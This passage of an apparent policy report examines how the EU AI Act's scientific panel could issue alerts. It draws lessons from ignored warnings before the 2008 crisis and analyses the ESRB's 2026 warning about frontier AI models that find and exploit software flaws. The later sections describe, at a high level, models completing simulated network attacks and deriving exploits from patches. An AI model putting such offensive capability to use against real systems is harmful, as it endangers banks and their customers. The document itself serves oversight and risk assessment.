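The panel adopts its rules of procedure by simple majority, but only if the secretariat proposes them and agrees to them. *Article 68* of the AI Act forbids members to seek or take instructions from anyone, which protects the panel's conclusions much more than its timetable or agenda. At the panel's meeting on 23 November 2026, the AI Office presented its priorities and invited members to suggest topics "for discussion with the AI Office", according to the European Commission. This is normal for an advisory body, but awkward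 for one that may need to tell the same office that it has missed something.

The regulation requires the secretariat to publish the rules of procedure. The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, has the members' biographies and declarations but no rules. Uuk reports that the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents industry and civil society, adopted its rules on 16 November, and that the European Artificial Intelligence Board endorsed new ones on 18 November. The panel may also have adopted rules that are not yet online. Until they are published, outsiders cannot tell how long a vote on an alert would take, whether members could vote remotely or whether anyone would record a dissent.

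The pay rules also favour the AI Office's agenda. Under Article 9 of the regulation, the Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Preparing an alert is one of the panel's tasks, but if members start one on their own initiative, the AI Office has not requested it, so on this wording they receive only travel expenses. That will probably bother a freelance researcher who has to give up two weeks of paid work to draft an alert, though a professor on a full salary may not mind.

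The AI Office could solve this without a change in the law by making a standing request for work on each main danger, so that early work on an alert counts as requested. A better solution would be to amend Article 9 to cover any alert that a set number of members support, because a standing request still lets the AI Office choose which dangers to include.

### What the ban on company contracts leaves out

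The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) bars anyone who works for or has a contract with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, from the day they apply until the end of their term. The Implementing Regulation is slightly looser because it covers only relationships that "could affect their independence". This limit is sensible, since without it the ban would cover anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription.

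The ban does not cover past jobs, shares or research money, but the call requires applicants to declare them on a form, which the Commission publishes for every member. Applicants must list relevant jobs, consultancies and advisory posts from the past five years, and any support that they or their research institution received from bodies with an interest in the field. They must also declare current investments above a set value, patents, and relevant interests of close relatives. A declared interest does not automatically disqualify anyone. The Commission can reject the applicant, exclude the member from certain meetings or drafting work, or require the member to abstain from a discussion or vote.

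A former employee with shares in an AI company could therefore sit on the panel if the Commission judged the conflict manageable. A professor whose laboratory depends on a company's grant could too, as long as the contract is with the university. Two of the 60 members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. Such experience is valuable because few outsiders know what a company can measure before a launch. The call and the regulation set no waiting period after a member's term, so a member could join an AI company the next day, although the form requires members to report upcoming activities.

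Independent evaluators are a harder case. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, is on the panel, and Apollo has an agreement to work inside OpenAI. The ban applies to the member's own contracts, so an agreement between the two organisations may fall outside it. But an evaluator who personally signs a confidentiality agreement with an AI company does have a contract with it. The Commission should decide whether such a contract could affect the evaluator's independence before an alert depends on the answer. Excluding these evaluators would remove some of the panel's best-informed members, so it would be better to let them explain the evidence but not vote on the companies they evaluate.

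### Members with known views on AI risk

Members can also appear biased without any link to a company. Bengio signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Ó hÉigeartaigh was the founding executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Moës has led The Future Society, one of the groups behind the recent open letter asking EU leaders to enforce the AI Act in full. A company named in an alert would bring up these members' backgrounds.

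The objection is partly fair. A person who has spent years predicting or dismissing a danger has a reputation at stake when evidence of it appears. The declaration form takes this into account by having applicants state whether they have held a position in which they "defended an opinion" in the field. But the selection rules, which balance expertise, nationality and gender, do not require any spread of opinion on how dangerous AI is.

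Excluding everyone with a known view would be a mistake because it would remove many of the people who have studied the question longest. Committees that set interest rates routinely include members known for worrying more about inflation or more about jobs, and few people think this disqualifies them. The greater danger is that members who agree from the start will stop checking one another, which contributed to the IMF's failures before 2008. The panel could include a sceptic in the group of three that prepares each alert. Agreeing on triggers in advance would also help.

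### Consensus, majorities and dissent

Consensus gives a warning the most authority, because nobody can dismiss it as the work of a faction. But members who have to agree on every sentence tend to drop what they're least sure of, which may be the worst case. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had this problem in 2007. Its main projection, that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice sheets, because scientists did not yet understand it well enough to estimate it. The report stated the omission, but many readers remembered only the range. Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued in *Science* that year that the panel had played down the extreme possibilities in its pursuit of consensus.

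Some of the evidence on consensus is more favourable. In experiments published in 2005, the economists Alan Blinder and John Morgan asked students to detect a change in a simulated economy, alone and in groups. The groups made better decisions than individuals and were no slower, and requiring unanimity instead of a majority made no significant difference to their speed. The task resembles a panel's job quite closely, but the groups were small, and the students had no employer or reputation to think about. In a group of 60 experts, a unanimity rule would give a veto to whoever was hardest to convince.

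A majority vote is faster and harder to block, but it discards how sure people are. Suppose every member thinks there is a 30% chance that a jump has occurred. If the chair asks whether one has, all 60 members will vote no. Yet in the worked example of the downsides of warning, a warning was worthwhile at any probability above 10%. The panel should therefore vote on whether to warn, and ask members for their probabilities in a separate question.

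Publishing dissents shows readers where the reasoning is weakest. When the US Financial Stability Oversight Council voted in 2014 to put the insurer MetLife under stricter supervision, its insurance expert, Roy Woodall, voted against the decision and published his reasons. A federal judge overturned the decision in 2016. Warning bodies may not want to give their opponents such material, but a company's lawyers would probably find the weak points anyway.

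Publishing the discussion is riskier. In 1993 the committee that sets US interest rates agreed to release full transcripts of its meetings after five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. This suggests a panel should publish its vote count and any written dissent, but keep the discussion confidential.

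### A lower-grade notice from a minority

An alert that wins 30 of 60 votes has the same legal effect as one that wins none, although it is useful to know that half the panel is worried. The panel could let a minority send the AI Office a lower-status notice, in which those members could ask a question or request a test without claiming to speak for everyone. A suitable minimum would be 20 members, the same one-third share that can already authorise a request for company documents.

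The law leaves some room for this. Article 68 refers to procedures for the panel "and its members" to issue alerts, which might suggest that individuals could do so. The Implementing Regulation ruled that out for qualified alerts by requiring a majority, but it doesn't prohibit a less formal notice. The panel has already done something similar by contributing questions to the Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn.

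There is little direct evidence on how well minority notices work. The closest well-known example is probably the US Supreme Court, where four of the nine justices can decide to hear a case that the other five would refuse, though they cannot decide its outcome on their own. The main risk for a panel is that a determined group would send so many notices that the AI Office stopped reading them, so a limit of a few a year might be wise.

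### Recording and combining probabilities

Members can also write down their probabilities separately before they discuss the case, and combine them afterwards. This keeps senior members from influencing the others' initial estimates and preserves information that a vote would lose. The best-known method is Delphi, in which experts give anonymous estimates, see a summary of the others' estimates and reasons, and then revise their own. Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review of experiments found that Delphi was more accurate than the average of the initial estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in two. It was more accurate than ordinary group discussion in five studies and less accurate in one. Many of the studies used students and general-knowledge questions, so they are weaker evidence of how well Delphi works for experts facing an unfamiliar danger.

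Experts may still disagree after sharing their reasons. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 experts and skilled forecasters spend months debating the risk of human extinction. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median forecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group had changed its estimate much. A panel with this kind of disagreement should report both figures, because a single average would describe a view that hardly anyone holds.

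Whether the panel warns can depend on how it combines its members' estimates. Suppose five members put the chance of a dangerous jump at 1%, 3%, 5%, 20% and 60%, and the panel has agreed to warn above 10%. It would warn if it used the mean (17.8%) but not if it used the median (5%).

| Method | Combined estimate | Warn? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.8% | Yes |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 8.3% | No |
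| Median | 5% | No |

The mean gives a lot of weight to the member at 60%, and the median ignores how far that member is from the others. Which is better depends on why they disagree. If the member at 60% is the rapporteur and the only one who has read the company's documents, the median discards the panel's best evidence. If all five have read the same material, the high estimate may be a mistake. The panel should therefore mark the estimates of members who have seen confidential documents, and it should choose its method before it sees any numbers.

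The strongest evidence for combining forecasts comes from a tournament that the US intelligence services ran from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, gave more weight to people with a good record and then pushed the average closer to 0% or 100%, on the theory that each forecaster held only part of the relevant information. This worked well on political questions that mostly resolved within a year, but pushing the average toward the extremes could be dangerous for rare events. Squaring the odds, a simple version of the adjustment, would turn the 8.3% in the example into less than 1%. A panel with no record of past jumps to check against should leave the adjustment out.

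A panel of 60 could combine these methods in about a week:

1. Any three members open a case, the same number who can already request a hearing.
2. Within two days, every member without a conflict privately records the probability that the jump is real and the probability of serious harm if nobody acts.
3. Three members, including one who doubts the case, write up the evidence.
4. The panel discusses the anonymous estimates, and members revise their own.
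5. Members vote remotely, over two days, on whether to send the alert.
6. If the alert gets between 20 and 30 votes, its supporters may send the lower-grade notice instead.

The private estimates would take each member perhaps an hour, and they would be worth collecting even if the vote failed. If the median probability rose from 2% to 8% over three cases, the members would know that their concern was growing even though every vote had failed.

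## Why warnings before the 2008 crisis were not acted on

Even if a panel gathers good data, chooses a sensible threshold and votes to warn, the people it warns may do nothing. Several well-placed economists described serious weaknesses in the financial system one to five years before it failed, often in front of the officials best able to act. Their papers from those years are a more reliable record of what they foresaw than later interviews.

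### Credit booms under low inflation

The earliest of these warnings came from the BIS. *Asset prices, financial and monetary stability* (Lowe and Borio, 2002) argued that dangerous financial imbalances can build up while inflation is low, and that spotting them in advance is difficult but "not impossible". Claudio Borio and William White, the BIS's economic adviser, presented the argument in August 2003 at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, where the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City gathers leading central bankers every summer.

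*Whither monetary and financial stability?* (Borio and White, 2004) describes how such a boom develops. Deregulation lets banks lend more freely. If the central bank raises interest rates only when consumer prices threaten to rise, nothing restrains that lending while inflation stays low. Rising asset prices support more borrowing, and when those prices fall, many borrowers fail together. A trusted central bank can make this worse, which Borio and White call the "paradox of credibility". People who expect low inflation raise wages and prices less, so an unsustainable boom takes longer to raise inflation.

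In their data, output was more than 1% below trend in 39% of all quarters. When credit and share prices had both risen far above trend, the figure was 64% in the third year afterwards and 71% in the fourth. When output had also been well above trend, the figure reached 100%, but the data included only nine such cases.

Borio and White foresaw that the financial system would be vulnerable to a boom in credit and asset prices that ordinary indicators would miss. They noticed that measures of risk tend to be lowest near the peak, when the danger is greatest. But they did not say what would trigger a crisis or when, and they thought new financial instruments had made the system more resilient to outside shocks. In 2007, some of those instruments spread the losses on American mortgages. They claimed only that their interpretation was reasonable and deserved further study, which gave busy central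 bankers little reason to act at the time.

### Rajan's speech and Kohn's reply

Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, spoke at the same symposium on 27 August 2005. The meeting was a tribute to Alan Greenspan, who was about to retire after 18 years as chairman of the Federal Reserve.

Rajan (2005), in *The Greenspan Era*, began with fund managers' pay, which rises a lot when they beat their competitors and drops less when they fall behind. This gives them an incentive to take risks that rarely go wrong, such as guaranteeing someone else's debt, which brings in steady fees until the borrower defaults. They also have an incentive to copy one another, since a manager who loses money along with everyone else can blame the crash.

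Rajan doubted that banks would be a steadying influence. They sold most of their mortgages but usually kept the slice that took the first losses, and they had promised emergency loans to companies. They also relied more than before on trading in markets that might freeze. He thought these changes might create "a greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown".

Rajan's warning was close to what happened. He did not predict when the crisis would happen or that American sub-prime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit histories) would set it off. He also emphasized fund managers more than the banks and securities firms that later needed rescuing. He said that nobody would know whether his worries were serious until something tested the system, and that the views were his own, not the IMF's.

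Donald Kohn, a Federal Reserve governor who had already commented on a draft of Rajan's paper, *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (Rajan, 2005), replied the same morning. In *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (Kohn, 2005), he accepted that individual investors might be taking more risk but denied that this made the whole system more dangerous. He argued that output and inflation had been unusually stable for twenty years, and that lenders had kept lending even after share prices collapsed and defaults rose between 2001 and 2003. Asset prices had not become more volatile, and option prices suggested that traders expected them to stay stable. He added that Japan, which still relied on old-fashioned banks, had suffered the worst financial troubles of any industrial country in the previous fifteen years.

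Others were harsher. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called the premise of the paper "largely misguided".

The main disagreement was over whether the shocks of 2001 to 2003 had really tested the system. Rajan had already pointed out in his speech that a fall in share prices may do less damage than a shock to credit. Kohn's evidence from calm markets was even weaker. Borio and White had told the same conference two years earlier that markets look calmest near the top of a boom. Both theories therefore predicted calm, so observing it could not show which was right.

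### The Bank of England's reassuring headlines

The Bank of England published warnings twice a year in its *Financial Stability Report*. The July 2006 report lists six vulnerabilities, including unusually low rewards for taking risk, heavy company borrowing and the growing importance of large international banks. It also notes that British banks relied increasingly on wholesale funding, meaning money borrowed from other institutions and investors instead of from ordinary savers. Possible triggers included avian flu, oil prices and political tension. The Bank thought "far and away the most likely outcome" in the near term was that none of the six would lead to trouble.

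The Bank of England's next *Financial Stability Report* (2007) went to print on 23 April 2007, when losses on American sub-prime mortgages were already growing. Its overview opens with "The UK financial system remains highly resilient." Below that, the Bank described three risks that all became real within months: lenders who sell on their loans have less reason to check borrowers, investors may rely too much on credit ratings, and, if buyers disappeared, a bank could get stuck with loans it had planned to sell.

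The Bank saw sub-prime lending mainly as an example of what could go wrong in a "more significant market", such as lending to companies. Its stress tests suggested that none of the six vulnerabilities alone would much damage British banks' capital, though several together could. It had acknowledged in 2006 that such tests were better at capturing credit losses than cash shortages. The run on Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that depended on wholesale funding, began on 14 September 2007, less than five months after the report went to press. In October 2008 the government announced £37 billion of new capital for three large banks.

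The Bank of England identified the weaknesses fairly well, but misjudged the trigger and badly underestimated the size of the crisis. Its warnings were also easy to miss. The press notice for its 2006 report, *Balancing Risk and Return in the UK Financial System*, mentions high profitability and flexibility before the vulnerabilities, so a reader who gave it only a minute would have come away reassured.

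### Why the IMF gave few clear warnings

*IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) examined how the IMF had monitored the world economy and its member countries from 2004 to 2007. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which does not report to IMF management, interviewed national officials and surveyed IMF staff for the report. The office concluded that the IMF had given few clear warnings and that its main message had been overconfident. The IMF had praised some of the financial systems that later failed, and had played down the risks of housing booms and new financial products.

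The evaluators ranked groupthink among the main causes. Most of the IMF's economists had similar training and believed that markets would largely discipline themselves and that rich countries were unlikely to have a crisis. They focused on the risk that America's large trade deficit would cause a sudden fall in the dollar, and paid less attention to other dangers. Their standard models represented banks and asset markets only crudely. They were also uncomfortable challenging American and British officials, who had better data and many excellent economists of their own.

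The IMF's departments also shared too little with one another. Its *Global Financial Stability Report* described some of the risks that led to the crisis, but its reviews of the countries with the largest financial centres never included them. In one survey, almost half of the respondents in the departments that deal with individual countries said they seldom or never used the report. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office had complained about this "silo" structure in 2006, but the IMF did not act on the complaint.

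Staff had little incentive to disagree with their superiors. Several senior people told the evaluators that a strongly contrary view could "ruin one's career", while nobody suffered for a conventional assessment that turned out to be wrong. Staff reported no open pressure from the United States to change their conclusions, though officials in some other large countries pushed hard for softer wording. More often, staff censored themselves, and one remarked that "you're owned by these governments". Teams were franker with smaller countries than with large ones.

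The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office did not consider missing data a core reason for the IMF's failure to warn of the crisis. The IMF had figures on credit growth, borrowing and risky products, but it ignored or misread many of them. It had also warned about emerging markets with much poorer data. Better access to AI companies would therefore not by itself make a panel warn.

These findings call for some caution because the evaluators admit that they relied on judgement to rank the causes, and people interviewed after a disaster may prefer to blame their managers or the culture. But the 2006 complaint was made before the crisis, and the gap between the IMF's global and country reports can be seen in the reports themselves.

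### Six ways a warning can fail

The cases before 2008 suggest six kinds of failure, most of which an observer could have recognised at the time.

| What went wrong | Clearest case | What an observer could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gave a clear warning | IMF reviews of the largest economies | Whether risks in the global reports also appeared in the country reviews |
| A reassuring headline buried it | Bank of England, 2006 and 2007 | What someone who read only the first paragraph would learn |
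| It had no addressee | BIS papers | Whether the text asked a named authority to do something specific |
| The addressee lacked the power to act | Bank of England, as a recipient of the BIS's argument | What the law let the addressee do besides speak |
| The addressee disagreed and did not have to say why | Federal Reserve | Whether it had published reasons and a date for reviewing them |
| The addressee agreed but did not act | Britain's Financial Services Authority | Whether it had changed its demands on any firm |

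Borio and White wanted central banks and financial supervisors to work more closely together, so each could easily leave the problem to the other. In Britain, an official memorandum divided responsibility for financial stability among the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority (FSA). The parliamentary report *Banking Supervision and Regulation* later found that "it was not clear who was in charge".

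The Bank of England shared many of the BIS's concerns but no longer supervised banks. *Treasury*, a story in the mortgage trade publication MPA, quotes evidence from the Bank's governor, Mervyn King, that it had "no other policy instrument" than speeches when it worried about such risks. The banks that heard those speeches also had limited power, because a firm that cut back alone risked losing business to its competitors, as the Bank of England had noted in 2006.

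The FSA could have acted. The Independent's *MPs accuse regulators of being 'deficient'* reports that its chiefs, like King, told Parliament they had repeatedly warned banks in the first half of 2007. Yet the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* concluded that the FSA had "systematically failed" in its duty to stop Northern Rock from endangering the system. A supervisor has not acted on a warning if it repeats the warning in public but lets the bank carry on as before.

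The Federal Reserve's case is more complicated than the table suggests. It had real power, since it supervised large banking groups and could write rules for mortgage lending. Kohn also gave detailed reasons, although nothing obliged him to. But he spoke for himself, not the Federal Reserve, and nobody had to return to his arguments a year later, when house prices had stopped rising. A duty to explain, which several countries introduced after the crisis, would have added little in August 2005 unless it had also required a later review.

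When an authority doesn't respond to a warning, it can be very hard for outsiders to tell whether it disagrees, lacks the power to act or hasn't got round to it. They can ask the authority which it is, and a refusal to answer is also useful information.

### How much credit the warners deserve

People remember the economists who were right about 2008. Balzli and Schiessl (2009), in *The Man Nobody Wanted to Hear*, a profile of White in the German magazine Der Spiegel, portrays him as a prophet whom central bankers ignored in favour of Greenspan. But many people warn of many disasters in any given year. If 40 commentators each warn of a different one, and each has an independent 5% chance of being right by luck, the chance that at least one will look like a prophet is

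1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 0.87

or about 87%.

People tend to remember the warnings that came true, as the Bank of England's list of six vulnerabilities shows. Underpriced risk and distress at large international banks did lead to disaster, and lending to companies, especially property companies, also caused heavy losses. But the dollar rose in late 2008 instead of collapsing, payment systems kept working, and British home repossessions stayed below their peak of the early 1990s. A list that long would have included some part of almost any crisis. In late 2007 ICIS, a news service for the chemical industry, credited the Bank with correctly predicting the trouble in sub-prime lending, but did not mention that the same report had called the British financial system highly resilient.

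The later record of those who warned of the crisis is also mixed. White said in 2013 that conditions looked like 2007 again, only worse, and *Look out, we are heading for a crash again* (Hawkes, 2016) reports a similar warning from him. No comparable banking crisis followed in the next few years. In *New Monetary Policy Revolution* (2021), Philip Turner, a former BIS economist, argues that the "Jeremiahs" who expected the radical monetary policies adopted after the crisis to end in financial ruin "were proved wrong".

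Having been right about 2008 is weak evidence that someone will be right next time. A warning that explained how the damage would spread deserves more credit than a general prediction of a crash. By that standard, Rajan's warning does best and the IMF's warnings about the dollar do badly, even though a crisis did follow.

### The case for discounting the warnings

Policymakers in 2003 had good reasons not to follow the BIS's argument for raising interest rates. Inflation was already very low, with annual rates below 1% in 29% of the quarters that Borio and White counted for 2002, and many central bankers worried that prices would start to fall. Higher rates would have put people out of work at once, in exchange for an uncertain benefit several years later. Kohn pointed out that central banks had cut rates after 2001 partly to encourage investors to take risks again. An official who raised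 rates on the BIS's advice would have had to defend the decision for the next four years without a crisis to justify it.

Officials had less excuse for ignoring the easier options. Rajan suggested requiring fund managers to invest perhaps a tenth of their pay in the funds they ran and keep it there until a year after they left. Kohn replied that firms would find ways around such rules, recalling that a 1993 change in the taxation of executive pay had pushed companies towards stock options, which contributed to later scandals. That was a fair objection to Rajan's proposal, but it was no reason to avoid asking the largest banks how long they could survive if nobody would lend to them, which would have taken little effort.

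A small probability also doesn't justify doing nothing when the possible loss is enormous, as the earlier arithmetic on warnings showed. Rajan told the conference that policymakers "cannot forever plead uncertainty about costs and benefits" if inaction could be costly enough. Officials reasonably doubted that a crisis was coming, but they were wrong to use that doubt as a reason not to look more closely.

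### The same failures on an AI panel

The IMF's failure to warn could easily recur on an AI panel. Members may defer to company researchers, who have better data and often deeper technical knowledge, much as IMF staff deferred to American and British officials. Members of the EU Scientific Panel who want the Commission to reappoint them may also hesitate to embarrass the AI Office. If members' private estimates of the danger keep rising but nobody proposes an alert, that would be one sign of the same failure.

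Burying a warning is a bigger danger for bodies that publish long assessments. A UN Panel report could open with the benefits of AI and mention a jump in hacking ability a hundred pages later. The Bank of England's latest report has a similar structure to its 2007 one. According to Financial Institutions News' *Financial Stability Report shows resilience still good*, the July 2026 edition calls the financial system resilient overall while noting that advances in AI have increased cyber risks. The overall judgement may well be correct this time, but a busy reader could again miss the warning.

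A warning about AI may also reach an authority that can deal with only part of the problem. If a new model can break into hospital networks, the AI Office can question the company that made it, but it does not run the hospitals. If a UN brief is addressed to every member state, each government might wait for another to respond.

The AI Office might agree with an alert but be unable to act on it, for example if someone has already stolen the model or the law does not cover a research version. A staff shortage can also prevent action. The British Treasury was "chronically short of officials with relevant expertise" in 2007, according to the BBC's *Is the Treasury prepared for the next crash?* The AI Office's small evaluation unit could have the same problem.

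Officials who disagree with an alert will probably reason much as Kohn did and say that companies have released many powerful models, that people predicted disaster each time, and that society coped. The panel should ask whether any of those earlier models could have caused the harm it now fears. If not, their safe release should reassure the panel no more than the banks' survival of the 2001 stock-market crash should have reassured officials before 2008.

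The AI Office could also accept the alert and open an inquiry, but still be reading the company's documents when the next model comes out. To outsiders, this would look like action, as the FSA's speeches did. The panel could check whether the alert had led the company to delay a release, restrict access or fix anything.

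## Wording, addressing and publishing a warning

On 25 June 2026 the ESRB adopted a warning about AI models that can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It has published the warning and the analysis behind it, and several authorities have responded publicly. An AI panel can therefore study what the ESRB claimed, whom it told and what the recipients did next.

### From "elevated" to "severe" in three months

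The ESRB's General Board reviews risks to the financial system every quarter. The ESRB's *Outcomes of the 61st General Board meeting* (2026) dates the board's spring meeting to 24 March, two weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The board rated systemic cyber risk "elevated" in March and "severe" in June, according to the ESRB's press release *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

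| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 March | The ESRB's board meets; its March rating of cyber risk is "elevated" |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| About three weeks later | AISI reports similar results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
| 15 May | Three UK authorities issue a joint statement |
| 25 June | The ESRB's board adopts the warning; its June rating is "severe" |
| 2 July | A summary of the meeting discloses the new rating |
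| 7 July | The ESRB publishes the warning |

British authorities moved faster than the ESRB. Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Bailey saw major cybersecurity risks from Mythos in April. On 15 May the finance ministry, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority told firms to prepare, judging that the models' cyber skills were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve". They did so 38 days after the Mythos announcement, while the ESRB took 79 days to adopt its warning and 91 to publish it. Much of the difference is probably because the ESRB's spring meeting fell just before the announcement.

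The first public sign of the new rating was easy to miss. The ESRB's *Outcomes of the 62nd General Board meeting* (2026), published on 2 July, opens with the financial system's resilience to the war in the Middle East. Cyber risk comes third of four main points, in a sentence that begins with the easing of other risks. The text below has one sentence on AI and no advice. A bank manager who read it closely would have learned that cyber risk was severe, but the ESRB did not say what it wanted anyone to do until five days later.

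The twelve days between adoption and publication probably helped with coordination. The warning came out on 7 July together with a letter from the ECB to large banks and a statement of support from the EU's three financial supervisory authorities.

### Less time, shared suppliers and three imbalances

The main argument in the ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) is about time. A researcher who finds a serious flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately, and the maker often has 90 days to issue a repair, called a patch. Banks test each patch before they install it, because a bad patch can stop payments just as an attack can. This system worked because people rarely found such flaws and experts needed days or weeks to turn one into a working attack.

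The ESRB believes that the newest models can do that work in minutes or hours and will find many more flaws. A bank that receives dozens of urgent patches at once must either leave known flaws unfixed or install patches it has not properly tested.

Patches can even help attackers. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), the analysis that accompanied the warning, explains that a model can work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs. Attackers can then target any organisation that has not yet installed the patch.

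Banks run much of the same software and rely on the same few cloud companies, so one flaw could expose many of them in the same week and become a problem for the whole financial system. The ESRB is especially concerned about payment and settlement systems, which customers cannot easily replace.

The ESRB also describes three asymmetries. The first is between countries, because most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese. Free Malaysia Today's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026) reports that euro area banks had no access to Mythos in May, when large American banks were already using it to find and fix weaknesses. The second is between attackers and defenders, because attackers don't have to keep customers online or maintain old systems. The third is between large and small institutions. A small bank pays nearly as much as a large one for specialist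 staff and software licences, and if it falls behind, it can endanger the institutions connected to it.

The ESRB expects AI to help defenders more in the long run and attackers more over the next few years. It bases the long-run view on earlier changes in technology, which is reasonable but limited evidence. Its call for wider access is in tension with its fear that criminals will obtain these models through leaks or theft, because every additional organisation with access is another place from which a model could leak. In its warning, the ESRB asks for "adequate and proportionate" access without discussing that trade-off.

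### The evidence behind the warning

The warning presents almost no data. Most of the evidence is in the accompanying analysis, which names Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as its examples and relies on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The ESRB reports that the latest models can complete the whole attack, while models from the end of 2025 completed 34% of it on average.

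That comparison probably makes the jump look larger than it was, because it compares the new models' best attempts with the older models' average. A like-for-like comparison would set the older average of 34% against Mythos Preview's average of about 69% in AISI's first tests, with Opus 4.6 in between at 50%. The average still doubled in a few months, which is alarming.

The ESRB's warning also omits several qualifications in the analysis. In the analysis, the models "are reported to be" highly capable. A footnote defines "fully automated" as meaning that people can build the model into a chain of tools that then needs no human help, not that the model runs the whole attack by itself. Another footnote notes that there is little data on real-world use. The warning instead describes the models as "autonomously executing full-scale cyber-attacks".

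The evidence is weakest on whether such attacks would succeed against banks. AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, while large banks have many. The analysis includes three scenarios. In the mildest, criminals rob small banks and cryptocurrency firms without harming the wider system. The ESRB doesn't estimate how likely any of the scenarios is, so readers can use them to understand how a crisis might develop but not to judge how much to worry about one.

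Part of the analysis was also out of date when it appeared. It describes Anthropic's latest models as unavailable outside the United States because of American export controls, but Anthropic had restored access on 1 July, six days before publication, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A warning should therefore give the date of its evidence as well as its release date.

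### What the ESRB left out

The warning names no AI model or company. It concerns "frontier AI models", defined as advanced general-purpose models "capable of materially affecting offensive or defensive cyber operations". The definition includes no test or score, so two supervisors could disagree about whether a given model meets it.

The warning also gives no probability. It is addressed to "relevant authorities" in general, describes the action needed only in broad terms and sets no date for a reply. Some of this follows from the ESRB's rules, which reserve specific requests for recommendations. The ESRB committed to reassessing the danger every quarter but did not explain what would lead it to lower the rating or end the warning.

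A busy reader would also struggle with the language. The ESRB begins the main section by saying that the rapid development of "FAIMs", its abbreviation for frontier AI models, "brings material changes to the risk landscape". A plainer first sentence would be: "AI models can now turn a software flaw into an attack within hours, so banks must repair flaws much faster."

### What followed the warning

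The ECB's letter contained most of what the warning lacked. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) wrote as chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board to the chief executive of every bank the ECB supervises directly. She asked each bank for an action plan by 31 October that set out resources, responsibilities and a timetable. The plans had to cover faster patching, better detection of intruders and checks on outside suppliers, starting with systems that anyone on the internet can reach. Supervisors would discuss each plan with the bank and monitor its progress.

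The ECB also freed up time for the work by postponing its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September to February, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). AI panels could likewise postpone routine paperwork, since the same few specialists often have to handle both that and the emergency.

Buch wrote that AI developments "do not introduce entirely new risks" but make existing ones faster and larger. On the same day, the ESRB announced a "paradigm shift". The two descriptions are compatible, but a bank that wanted to do less could quote Buch's milder one.

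The EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets immediately backed the ESRB's warning. In ESMA's *The ESAs support ESRB warning on systemic cyber risks* (2026), they urged firms to adapt their defences and noted the ESRB's call for more European capacity, but did not commit anyone to provide it. On 31 July they issued a joint statement on governance and supervision, which ESMA (2026) presented as a basis for discussions between supervisors and firms.

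Some national regulators responded by passing the message on, which does not show that any bank became safer. Malta's MFSA reprinted the ESRB's press release as *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System*, and Austria's FMA summarised the ECB's letter in *ECB urges banks to draw up action plans addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026).

By early December the ECB was reviewing the banks' plans, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks' Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026). *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest annual review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters of them poor scores. These figures are better evidence of how exposed banks were than of whether the warning worked, because old weaknesses take longer than a few months to repair.

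Calls for further action continued. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, included a special feature on AI and cyber risk, and its foreword named reliance on a small group of suppliers as a danger. Clancy's *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (2026) reported on 3 December that authorities were under pressure to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies. The next day, iefimerida.gr's *Κίνδυνος τριπλού σοκ για το ευρωπαϊκό χρηματοπιστωτικό σύστημα* (2026) reported a new ESRB alarm, under a headline about a "triple shock" involving cyberattacks and AI.

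The complaint about technology companies points to a real gap. A bank can't install a patch until the software's maker has written one, and a letter to banks does little to speed that up. The EU supervisors oversee some critical technology suppliers and were already talking to them, but many programs that banks use come from companies or volunteers they don't oversee.

### What the warning caused and what was already under way

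Most of what happened after 7 July had begun earlier, so the ESRB should not get credit for all of it. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory arm, told banks in May that lack of access to Mythos was "not an excuse for inaction", as Free Malaysia Today reported. The Dutch central bank warned the same month that AI was speeding up attacks and leaving banks less time to respond, according to GRC Report's *Dutch Central Bank Warns Cyber Threats, Private Credit & Geopolitical Conflict*. The EU's supervisory authorities also said they had been raising the issue since the first such models came out.

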